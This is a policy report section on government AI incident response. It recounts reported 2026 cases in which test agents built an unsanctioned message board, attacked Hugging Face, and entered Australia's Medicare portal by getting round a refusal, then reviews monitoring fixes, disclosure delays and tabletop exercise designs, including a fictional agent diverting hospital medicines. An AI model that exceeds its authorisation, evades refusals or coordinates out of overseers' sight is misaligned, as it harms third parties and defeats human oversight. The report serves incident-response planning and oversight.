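Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said that an autonomous AI system had driven the whole intrusion, and that the company had detected this largely with its own AI. It did not know whose agents they were. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company had not established whether the attacker used a model on a company's servers or an open-weight one. An official working through the decision tree for open-weight models would have spent four days on the first question.

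OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered partly by luck that they were probably investigating the same incident. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer and asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.) Two days later, a monitoring tool detected separate activity by agents inside OpenAI's systems. While investigating, OpenAI found login credentials for Hugging Face and asked Hugging Face to help cancel them. The companies made the connection when Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. In its account of this first response, OpenAI mentions lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and two research organisations, but no public authority.

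OpenAI might have prevented the attack if it had acted on its own warnings. The alarm went off on 27 June and people investigated it, but they let the test continue. When the tests resumed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

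The two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore leaves out the decision of 27 June and everything the company did after the attack, which a government planning its own response would most want an outsider to check.

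### The Medicare portal

The Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct who knew what, in Australian Eastern Standard Time. (When the agent entered the portal it was still 18 June in the United States, which is the date most reports give.)

| Date and time | What happened |
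|---|---|
| 19 June, about 04:00–05:00 | An agent researching medical spending enters the portal and retrieves non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past training and test runs |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Services Australia finds the email in its daily check |
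| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, rates the impact "low", tells the Australian Signals Directorate at 17:26 and takes the portal offline at 18:00 |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers receive a briefing |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
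| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

Nobody in Australia had noticed the intrusion. At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email, Information Age reports in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify, Jose reported in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

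OpenAI attributed its month of silence to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon also said staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That helps explain why OpenAI used a mailbox meant for outsiders who have spotted a weakness, though such a mailbox is much less suitable for a company whose own agent has already exploited one. The two sides had a better channel. In early September, about three weeks after OpenAI recorded the incident, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

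The delay continued inside the government, where the email went unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia then spent four days checking it before telling the Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. On 18 September, its head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything "without mutual agreement". A day later, an aide to the minister asked him whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. It hadn't, and he offered to "circle back with them next week".

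Public bodies had some control over the portal but very little over OpenAI. Services Australia could take its site offline, and the Signals Directorate could ask OpenAI questions. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Rebecca Johnson, who researches AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models".

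### Where the time went

The table counts from 11 July for Hugging Face, when agents entered its production systems, and uses Australian dates for Medicare.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion to detection by the victim | About 2 days at most | The victim never detected it |
| Intrusion to discovery by OpenAI | 9 days | 54 days |
| OpenAI's discovery to notice to the victim | Same day | 29 days |
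| Notice to announcement of OpenAI's role | 1 day | 14 days |
| Intrusion to first public announcement | 5 days | 97 days |

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, and most of the public anger concerned the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its notice. But more than half of the 97 days had passed before OpenAI knew anything. If a law had required notice within 48 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard by day 56 instead of day 83. A reporting deadline is worth having, but shortening the time before discovery requires companies to monitor their agents while they run.

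Both cases are also ones that somebody eventually found. If other intrusions have gone unnoticed, the typical interval is longer than either column suggests.

### One company after another

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's cases involved three organisations and dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest known warning about this kind of failure was therefore about three months old when the public first heard of it.

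A shared warning system would have helped only if someone had known what to report. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because it searched its old records after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts in the same period and told the Australian inquiry that it had found no similar case there. One company's disclosure can prompt another to search its own records, so early disclosure is valuable even when the damage is slight.

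Officials who receive a single notice can't easily see the pattern either. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Services Australia assessed its own case in isolation and called it low impact. On 18 September someone in the minister's office read in the news that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents, and asked whether the Medicare case was related. A government would do better to learn about related incidents from a central register than from the news.

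Shared suppliers make the problem worse. The internal service that OpenAI's agents took over was a copy of Artifactory, which the software company JFrog also sells to other businesses. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July so that JFrog could fix it for everyone. With a separate warning that agents had found and used the flaw during a test, other laboratories would have known what to look for in their own tests.

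### How the games compare

RAND's players anticipated several of these problems. They wanted rapid attribution, and in Robot Insurgency investigators identify the culprit a week after the attack. The real investigation also took a week, counting from the end of the attack. But the players had imagined government experts taking apart a captured agent, whereas the actual evidence was a match between two companies' records. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face would have had much less evidence.

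Players also worried about depending on companies for information during an attack, and Australia learned that an attack had happened only because a company told it. The players' complaint that no plan existed also fits the Australian emails well, since officials were still working out whom to tell nine days after the notice arrived.

The games had largely missed how slowly news of an incident travels, and how small the harm may be. Robot Insurgency opens with 26 deaths, so no player has to argue that the matter deserves a meeting. In Australia, Marles described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He was right about the data, which included no patient records as far as anyone has found. Few governments would use emergency powers over some health statistics, and they probably shouldn't. Yet the incident mattered mainly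 because an AI system was refused and found a way round the refusal, which a scale that measures only lost data doesn't count. Agencies could fix this with little effort by adding a second rating for how far a system exceeded its authorisation, and requiring that high scores be reported to the AI Safety Institute the same day.

The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation came closer to the real events because its first reports were ambiguous. But even in that simulation, the reports had already reached the people who needed them.

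### Official findings and OpenAI's changes

Australia's inquiries had produced two sets of findings by early December 2026. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. HeadTopics reports that one is to clarify when agencies must pass on an incident, and another is to shut down or separate old systems that don't need an internet connection. The review also asks officials to consider deadlines for companies' reports but does not itself create any duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

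A parliamentary committee had already written to Albanese on 12 October, asking for independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such experts might shorten the 54 days as well as the 29, if they can see test records as well as finished reports. The committee's final report in November added reporting deadlines. It also proposed that regulators should not base penalties on what companies have to disclose, though they could still investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). This is a sensible trade, because a company that expects a fine has a strong reason to delay its report by continuing to validate the facts.

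OpenAI is now extending automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, staff confirmed that something odd was happening and let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

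Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify the people affected by an incident before it fully understood what had happened. In one early example, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company is also reviewing tests back to November 2025. Faster notice will bring agencies more trivial or mistaken reports, and Services Australia needed four days to check a single accurate one.

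### Four injects for a future exercise

The two timelines can supply most of the material for an exercise with three cells: an AI company, a public agency and the ministry above it. The testing contractor in the last inject is invented.

| Scenario time | Sender and recipient | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, Monday 16:00 | Monitoring team to the AI company's head of security | Agents in a test are exchanging messages through a channel that nobody set up for them; stopping the test would delay a new model by a week | Stop or continue, and whether to tell anyone outside |
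| Turn 1, Thursday 02:40 | AI company to the agency's public mailbox | The company reports a weakness in a statistics website and mentions in the third paragraph that its own agent used it | Who reads the email, how serious it is and who else must hear |
| Turn 2, the next Tuesday 10:00 | A software firm to the press | Autonomous agents have attacked the firm, and it doesn't know whose they are | Whether the ministry can make every AI company search its records |
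| Turn 2, the next Friday 09:00 | A second AI company to the ministry | Its agents also entered outside systems, three months ago, in tests run by a contractor that the first company uses too; nobody has suffered serious harm | Whether several minor incidents justify halting the contractor's tests, and under which law |

The organisers should send the first inject only to the company cell. If its players tell nobody, the control team should let the ministry begin the second turn knowing nothing. The second inject works best among about thirty routine emails, with no announcement from the facilitator.

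A tabletop exercise can't reproduce nine days of waiting, but at the end of each scenario day the facilitator can have every cell write down what it thinks has happened and whom it has told. Comparing the sheets shows where information stopped being passed on. Players can also try to improve on the times in the Australian record, in which it took 36 hours for anyone to read the email, five and a half days for the cyber agency to hear, and nine days for the AI Safety Institute to hear.

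## Public pressure over the moral standing of AI: an exercise still to be designed

An official who orders a harmful AI agent shut down may find that many people want it spared for its own sake. No government appears to have published an exercise on this kind of pressure. The scenario library has no class for it, and nobody speaks up for the agents in the published accounts of RAND's loss-of-control games. But a few exercises are similar enough to be useful, and there is now some evidence about who might apply the pressure and what they would want.

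### The nearest exercises

RAND's seven Societal Warfare games, in which China exploits American anger about AI, ran from June 2025 to April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students and academics. RAND reports that they concluded the Chinese messages worked because the audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. A government that told the same people their favourite chatbot was only a program would meet the same distrust. Players also saw that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies. This matters for disputes over moral standing because American states have taken the lead in legislating on the status of AI.

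RAND's Business and Civil Society games deal more directly with whether people still accept those in charge. RAND reports their results together with those of an Economic Crisis scenario, so it is hard to tell which findings came from which. In the combined results, players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight and capture political processes. In a dispute over moral standing, the company would own the model, hold most of the evidence about it and be able to contact its users directly. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) suggests that unions, professional bodies and community organisations could provide credible information about AI, which is a good reason to include them as players.

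The closest precedent for the moral side of the problem comes from animal welfare. In September 2025, nineteen leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw for the AGI and Animals wargame. They played governments, AI laboratories, meat producers, campaigners, funders and the media over four rounds in three hours. The scenario began in January 2029, with China exporting AI-run chicken farming to Africa.

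The campaigners did badly in the game. Wherever war, unemployment or rising prices threatened, governments cared more about cheap food and public order than about animals, and mass campaigns had no time to grow. Employees of one AI company went on strike over its work for animal agriculture. The strike succeeded until AI was good enough to replace the strikers, and the US government then ordered the company to fire them.

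The organisers don't present the game as a forecast. Every player came from the animal movement, so the governments in the game behaved as campaigners expect governments to behave. Every run also drifted towards a confrontation between the United States and China, and the organisers would now make players use more of their actions on animals. An exercise on AI moral standing could fail in the same way. If the scenario includes a war or a market crash, players will deal with that and may never reach the question of moral standing.

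### Signs that the pressure could come

Withdrawing a model can mobilise people. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Users protested again before OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Much of the anger was about what users would lose, such as a companion or a familiar way of working. The episode is good evidence that people will organise over a model, but weaker evidence that they will do so for the model's sake.

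Surveys leave similar room for doubt. The marketing firm Fractl found that 22% of users had formed an emotional connection with a chatbot, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. Another 16% had wondered whether their chatbot was sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, cited in the research overview *Digital Minds*, 71.1% of respondents thought people should treat sentient AI systems with respect, and 57.4% supported welfare standards for them. But someone can hold both views and still believe that no AI system is sentient.

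These figures may still understate the concern. According to Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (March 2026), Sentience Institute researchers reported that participants from Prolific, an online panel many academics use, may show much less moral concern for AI than nationally representative samples do.

Well-known people have also begun to take sides. In 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins talked with Anthropic's Claude for three days and then declared it conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called him "very likely wrong", as Will, Mitch and colleagues report in *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*.

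American legislators have so far mostly acted against AI standing. Since 2022, lawmakers in twelve states have introduced bills that ban legal personhood for AI, declare AI systems non-conscious or do something similar. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*. Ohio's House Bill 469 would label AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar them from owning property, serving as company executives or marrying. Cody Maynard, who sponsored a similar bill in Oklahoma, said in January 2026 that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He also wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026).

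Some of these bills confuse legal personhood with sentience. Lawmakers can grant or withhold personhood for practical reasons, and corporations have it although nobody thinks they feel pain. Sentience is a question of fact that a vote can't settle. A legislature worried about liability can deny AI systems personhood without ruling on whether they are sentient. Some legal scholars even think a form of personhood could improve accountability. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose an "Algorithmic Corporation" that would make it possible to identify which agent caused a given harm.

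*Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* reports almost no organised opposition to the bills. Early in 2026, a coalition of unions, faith groups and AI researchers demanded "No AI Personhood" in a public declaration. So the better-organised pressure currently comes from people who want governments to deny AI any standing. An exercise should include them as well as the petitioners who want to save a model.

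A New York law signed on 28 October 2026 forbids chatbots to produce anything that could make a minor believe the chatbot "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions", according to AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot. Courts can also order companies to delete AI models trained on unlawfully collected data, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. A court could therefore order the deletion of a popular model because of how its training data was collected, and users might object on the grounds that the model has moral standing.

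Petitioners could take some of their evidence from AI companies. Anthropic hired a researcher on AI welfare in 2024 and now publishes welfare assessments of its models. In the early 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, the model's responses included expressions of discomfort about being a product and a request for a say in decisions. When Anthropic retired the older Claude Opus 3, it interviewed the model about its preferences and then gave it a weekly newsletter to write, a step that drew some criticism. Anthropic also had the outside organisation Eleos and a clinical psychiatrist review Claude Mythos.

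Critics doubt how much such assessments can show. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz cites internal measurements in which a newer model appeared markedly happier once it recognised that the welfare team was asking the questions. According to Will and colleagues, he takes this as further evidence that models are learning to perform well on the assessments.

The Catholic Church has also joined the debate. In January 2026, in a message mainly about harm to people and their relationships, Pope Leo XIV warned about "overly affectionate" chatbots that simulate friendship and consciousness. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published by June, denies that AI systems have experiences or feel joy or pain. At its presentation in the Vatican, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah said his team kept finding internal states that function like joy, fear and grief, and that what this means "warrants ongoing discernment".

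### Prepare, prevent or wait

Sebo and Long (2023) argue in *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* that humans have a duty to give moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance, given the evidence, of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. They conclude that humans will owe those systems moral consideration and should start preparing now.

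The second premise is a forecast, and the first depends on how small a chance must be before people may ignore it. The philosopher Patrick Butlin puts the chance that today's systems are conscious at about 1%, according to Digital Minds Newsletter. A ministry would take a 1% chance of a flood seriously, but it would know roughly what a flood destroys. Nobody knows how much is at stake for a chatbot, or whether switching it off would harm it even if it were conscious. The argument is therefore much stronger for cheap precautions than for expensive ones.

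Lucius Caviola, who directs the research initiative Cambridge Digital Minds, expects the moral standing of AI to divide society whether or not any machine is conscious, because the science is so hard to settle and people have conflicting incentives. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued for precautions in proportion to the evidence, with panels of ordinary citizens helping to choose them. Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind also want continuing public deliberation. They think people could agree on how to treat AI systems even if they disagree about whether those systems are conscious.

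Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft thinks the danger is that AI will seem conscious. In January 2026 thousands of AI agents began posting on Moltbook, a social network for bots, and many wrote about their inner lives. Suleyman warned that people tend to mistake fluent mimicry for awareness, and he argues that companies should not build AI that seems conscious. Moltbook also warranted scepticism because one preprint found that humans had driven most of its viral stories. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worries that legal rights for AI might prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system.

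A rule against seeming conscious is easier to enforce than a test of consciousness, because officials can read what a chatbot writes. But if companies comply by training their models to deny having experiences, the denials are no longer evidence either way.

Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) calls it premature to spend scarce resources on the question while bias, disinformation and weapons development need attention. It argues that behaviour will in practice be the only evidence, and that AI models so far have no goals except those people give them. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 don't refute the claim about goals, since by OpenAI's account they were trying to complete assigned tasks. But the article also concedes that waiting too long is dangerous, because a society whose economy has come to depend on AI systems would find it hard to change how it treats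 them, much as societies kept slavery for thousands of years.

This objection is stronger against a large research programme than against an afternoon's exercise. Officials will have to answer a petition with a million signatures whether or not its premise is true.

Saad, in *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, wants developers to avoid creating systems that might have moral standing until people know how to treat them decently. Governments could encourage this with taxes, licences or extra evaluations for models with more of the features associated with consciousness. Saad acknowledges that such measures are currently outside mainstream politics, although people who worry about AI systems and people who worry only about humans could both support them. Developers might also learn to hide the relevant features from evaluators. Prevention comes too late for a model that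 already has millions of users, and the exercise below begins with such a model.

### Players and ground truth

The design below is for a three-hour tabletop exercise with 16 players, set in a federal country much like the United States. A company plans to withdraw Linnet, a fictional chatbot with 30 million users, and the federal government has to decide whether it should get involved.

The exercise would test whether officials can stop a dangerous system quickly when the public disagrees about whether the system matters morally. A measurable objective would be for the federal cell to identify, within 20 minutes of the first report of harm, which official can order the system stopped, under what legal power, and whether the order includes deletion.

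| Cell | Players | What only this cell knows at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Ministers for technology (chair), justice, health and the interior; head of the cybersecurity agency; press officer | Crisis lines have had hundreds of calls from distressed users |
| Company | Chief executive, head of security, head of model welfare | The full welfare assessment, and what it would cost to keep Linnet running |
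| Eastland | Governor, attorney general | Most voters support the state's law that AI systems are not sentient |
| Westland | Governor, attorney general | Two large employers want the state to be friendly to AI companies |
| Public groups | Organiser of the petition, union leader, bishop | Why their members support or oppose the petition |

The union leader and the bishop should oppose any standing for AI, so that the federal cell hears from both sides. The control team needs at least four people: a facilitator, a technical expert, someone to play the judge and someone to play the press.

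Nobody plays the model, Linnet, because an actor would give it a human or a robotic voice, and both would influence the players. Players who want to question it get a printed page of its answers, which is the same in every run. Depending on how the question is worded, Linnet either pleads with users not to let it go or says that it is a program and has no feelings.

The ground truth records how many copies of Linnet exist and who runs them. Its answer to "Is Linnet sentient?" should be that nobody in the scenario knows or can find out. The technical expert realistically gives the same answer. Will and colleagues report that the philosopher David Chalmers argues that none of the available tests can settle whether an AI system is conscious.

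### Two turns and six injects

Turn 1 opens on a Monday, two weeks before Linnet's withdrawal. The company says the model is expensive to run and its replacement is safer. Turn 2 is set five weeks later and, as in RAND's games, doesn't change with the players' advice. The company withdraws Linnet from the public on schedule but lets business customers keep using it for another three months, so copies are still in use.

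| Scenario time | Sender and recipient | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, Monday 09:00 | Petition's organiser to technology minister | 1.2 million people ask the government to stop the withdrawal; some say Linnet has feelings, others say they will lose a companion | Whether the government has any role, and which of the two concerns it is answering |
| Turn 1, Tuesday 18:00 | Newspaper to everyone | The paper publishes eight pages of a leaked welfare assessment of Linnet | Whether to demand the rest, and who should evaluate it |
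| Turn 1, Thursday 11:00 | Cybersecurity agency to federal cell | Bots probably run a fifth of the accounts that promote the petition, and nobody knows who controls them | Whether to say so publicly, and how to answer the real signatories |
| Turn 2, Monday 07:30 | Company to federal cell | An agent built on Linnet has diverted medicines from eleven hospitals and two patients have died; copies at two sites are still running despite an order to stop, and the company offers to delete Linnet altogether | Who can cut off the two sites, and whether to accept the offer |
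| Turn 2, Monday 10:00 | Judge to justice minister and company | A campaign group has asked the court to forbid deletion until a hearing in ten days, and the judge wants the government's view by 14:00 | Oppose the request, support it or propose terms |
| Turn 2, Monday 12:00 | Both states to company and federal cell | Eastland orders the company to delete every copy of Linnet within 24 hours; Westland forbids it to destroy any copy for 90 days | Which order the company should follow, and whether the federal government can suspend either |

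At the end of turn 1, the federal cell advises the head of government either to let the withdrawal go ahead, to ask for a delay or to order one. If it recommends an order, the justice minister has to name a law that allows it. At the end of every turn, the press officer reads out a public statement of no more than 50 words, and the bishop and the organiser each say whether their members would believe it. Under pressure, a minister may want to announce that Linnet is not conscious, which the government would have no way of showing.

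The third inject is meant to put the federal cell in an awkward position. If the cell dismisses the petition as a foreign operation, it insults the large majority of signatories, who are real people. If it says nothing and the story leaks, it appears to have hidden the bots. The control team should leave open who runs the bots, since the company, a hostile state and Linnet's more technical fans could each have a motive.

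In the ground truth for the second turn, Linnet causes harm because it is following a cost target that its operator never meant to apply to emergency supplies, and a technical fault keeps the stop order from reaching two sites. This explanation is consistent with Linnet either having a mind or not having one. If the organisers left it out, some players would assume that Linnet was defending itself, and the scenario would have suggested an answer to whether it has a mind.

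Eastland's order goes further than the exclusion laws described above, which mainly deny AI systems a status. The order also has to cover every copy the company holds, wherever it is. Otherwise the company could delete the copies in Eastland, keep the ones in Westland and obey both states.

### Stopping and deleting

Officials can stop the agent without deleting the model, so the court request doesn't force the government to choose between patients and Linnet.

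| Step | Effect on the emergency | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the two sites and stop the agent | Ends the diversion of medicines | Mostly; a copy can start again, but may lose what it was working on |
| End all business use | Prevents other agents built on Linnet from causing similar harm | Yes |
| Seal the model's weights (its trained parameters) in secure storage | Prevents reuse as long as nobody steals them | Yes |
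| Delete the weights and the agent's records | Rules out reuse of these copies, but destroys evidence about the deaths | No |

A federal cell that sees the distinction can order the first two steps by 08:00. At 14:00 it can tell the judge that it will keep the weights sealed until the hearing. Investigators would want the weights anyway, so the government could support preserving them without taking a position on moral standing. The American AI Kill Switch Act also mentions preserving weights.

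An inequality makes Sebo and Long's reasoning a little more exact. Let *p* be the chance that Linnet has moral standing and that deletion would wrong it, *H* the harm of deletion if so, and *K* the expected harm from keeping the weights, mainly through theft. On these considerations alone, keeping the weights is better when *pH* > *K*. If *p* is 1%, *H* must exceed 100 times *K*. Officials cannot measure *H*, but they can make *K* small with good security. By the same calculation, they have very little reason to leave the agent running, because *K* would then include more patient deaths.

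Sealed storage may still not satisfy the petitioners. Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Claude Opus 4.6, in its welfare assessment, identified more with particular running instances of itself than with all of them together. If Linnet gave similar answers, its supporters could argue that each conversation is a separate individual and that storing the weights saves none of them. The judge should therefore ask what the government proposes to keep. The weights are fairly easy to store, but keeping the conversation records would mean keeping the private messages of 30 million people.

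The conflict between the two states still has no technical solution, because the company can't both delete every copy by Tuesday and keep every copy for 90 days. The federal cell could ask a court to suspend Eastland's order, or persuade Eastland to accept sealed storage instead of deletion. The justice minister may find that no federal law gives the government a stronger option.

Players will probably consider some of the following measures. The times are rough planning values for the control team.

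| Measure | Who can take it | How fast it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the withdrawal | The company; the government only if a law allows it | Same day | It rewards whoever can organise, or fake, the largest petition |
| Support distressed users | Health services and the company | Days | Only the company knows who the users are |
| Independent review of the assessment | Outside experts with access to the model | Weeks | The experts may still disagree |
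| Emergency stop | The operator, the company or a national authority | Minutes at a cooperative site, longer elsewhere | Hospitals that rely on the agent need another way to order medicines |
| Sealed storage | The company, or a custodian the court appoints | Hours | Theft, and disputes about what to store |
| Citizens' panel | The government or parliament | Months | Too slow for this crisis |

### Stronger and weaker evidence

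To find out how much the evidence about sentience affects decisions, the organisers should prepare two versions of the leaked assessment that differ only in that evidence, and keep the rest of the exercise the same.

In the weaker version, Linnet's statements about its feelings change with the wording of the question, and its internal signs of contentment rise when it detects a welfare test. Outside reviewers can't reproduce the company's main result. In the stronger version, Linnet shows the same preferences across thousands of neutrally worded tests, and reviewers find internal states resembling distress that predict what it does next. It also keeps learning after release, which some theories link to consciousness. But two of the five reviewers still reject the conclusion that Linnet is conscious, because they think only living organisms can be. Neither version gives a probability, because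 players would argue about the number.

Researchers at the Sentience Institute found that describing an AI as "sentient" increased people's moral consideration for it more than describing it as "autonomous" did, while "autonomous" increased their sense of threat. The organisers should therefore use neither word in their own voice. They can refer to Linnet by name or as "the system", and leave such terms to the petitioners and the press.

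A handful of runs produces too few group decisions to measure the effect of the evidence. Suppose four groups read each version of the leak, and three groups with the stronger evidence decide to keep the weights, compared with one group with the weaker evidence. If the evidence made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The organisers should therefore also have all 16 players in each run vote in writing after reading the leak and before discussing it. Eight runs would give 64 votes on each version. If 40 players voted to keep the weights after reading the stronger version and 24 after the weaker one, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, provided the organisers had assigned players to groups at random.

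In the last half hour, each group reads the other version and says what it would have done differently. People tend to defend decisions they have already made, so these answers are less reliable than the votes. They still help explain why players decided as they did.

### What the notetakers record

The most important measurement is how long each group takes to order the agent stopped after the fourth inject. If groups with the stronger evidence take longer, that would give some support to Bengio's worry that concern for AI systems can make people slower to shut down dangerous ones. If both sets of groups take equally long because nobody knows who has the authority to cut off a private site, the government has an ordinary legal gap to fix.

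Notetakers should also record whether players, without being prompted, distinguish stopping Linnet from deleting it, and whether the public statement says with certainty that Linnet is or is not sentient. They should note the reason players give for each decision, because it can affect whether the decision lasts. If one minister keeps the weights because Linnet might suffer and another keeps them as evidence, only the first may choose differently after a new scientific report.

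If the two versions lead to different decisions, a government would benefit from having independent reviewers ready before a crisis, because it might otherwise base its policy on a leaked company document. If the decisions are the same, clear powers to stop, seal and preserve a system would be more urgent than better research on its mind.

Many ministries won't spend an afternoon on this subject before they have rehearsed a pandemic or a loss of control. They could start by adding the court request to a loss-of-control exercise they already plan to run. It would take about 20 minutes, and the lawyer in the room would have to say whether the emergency order covers deletion.

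## Exercises with several governments and companies

The two states that fight over Linnet share a federal government and its courts, but sovereign countries have no comparable authority to settle their disputes. An AI company may also have most of its customers in countries whose governments can't give it orders. Many AI exercises still include only one government.

### Three cabinets, one at a time

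Shamir and colleagues reported in July 2026 on the exercises that RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country's session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members over two turns. The scenario has criminals using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has funded and publicly backed the model's developer. In the second turn, the open-weight rival mentioned earlier appears, with equal capabilities and few safeguards.

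Because the state had backed FlowGPT's developer, acting against the company would damage a strategic asset and force the players to admit that they had failed to supervise a company they had promoted. They also couldn't assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. Participants thought that a government could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information, though this presumably works only if the contract includes disclosure terms before the crisis.

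Players also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. Agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. Players preferred giving the most exposed organisations specific advice over issuing broad public warnings or staying silent.

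The published findings pool the three sessions, so they don't show how German, Dutch and French officials differed. Any differences would have been hard to interpret anyway, because each country had only one session, and a second group of fifteen German officials might have disagreed with the first.

Separate sessions couldn't test cooperation either. Participants discussed whether to share threat intelligence with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps including adversaries, and concluded that international negotiations were too slow in the crisis. But no foreign government took part, so none could refuse a request, leak a warning or reply late. The players were all cabinet members, so nobody had to decide for the developer how much to reveal.

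The lack of independent testing may be a wider European problem. CEPA's opinion article *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* argues that Europe has legal authority over advanced models but no body that companies and security agencies trust to evaluate them. It contrasts this with the UK institute, which was designed to run tests.

In October 2026 RAND published a synthesis of 17 games held in Europe, or with European scenarios, between October 2025 and February 2026. It identifies the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players considered necessary for Europe. That list still has to be divided between national governments and the EU, because Europe has no single cabinet to act on it. Some of these games may also be among the 26 in RAND's synthesis on loss of control.

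### A day in Ottawa

Canada's government tried something less like a crisis. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and company representatives attended. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five futures they considered, all set around 2030:

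- AI stalls near its present level, and the main problem is misuse.
- AI becomes much more capable but stays below human level overall, and people gradually hand over decisions to it.
- Two or more actors control superintelligent systems, which far surpass people at most mental tasks, and might go to war.
- One actor controls such a system and could become a global tyrant.
- Nobody controls it.

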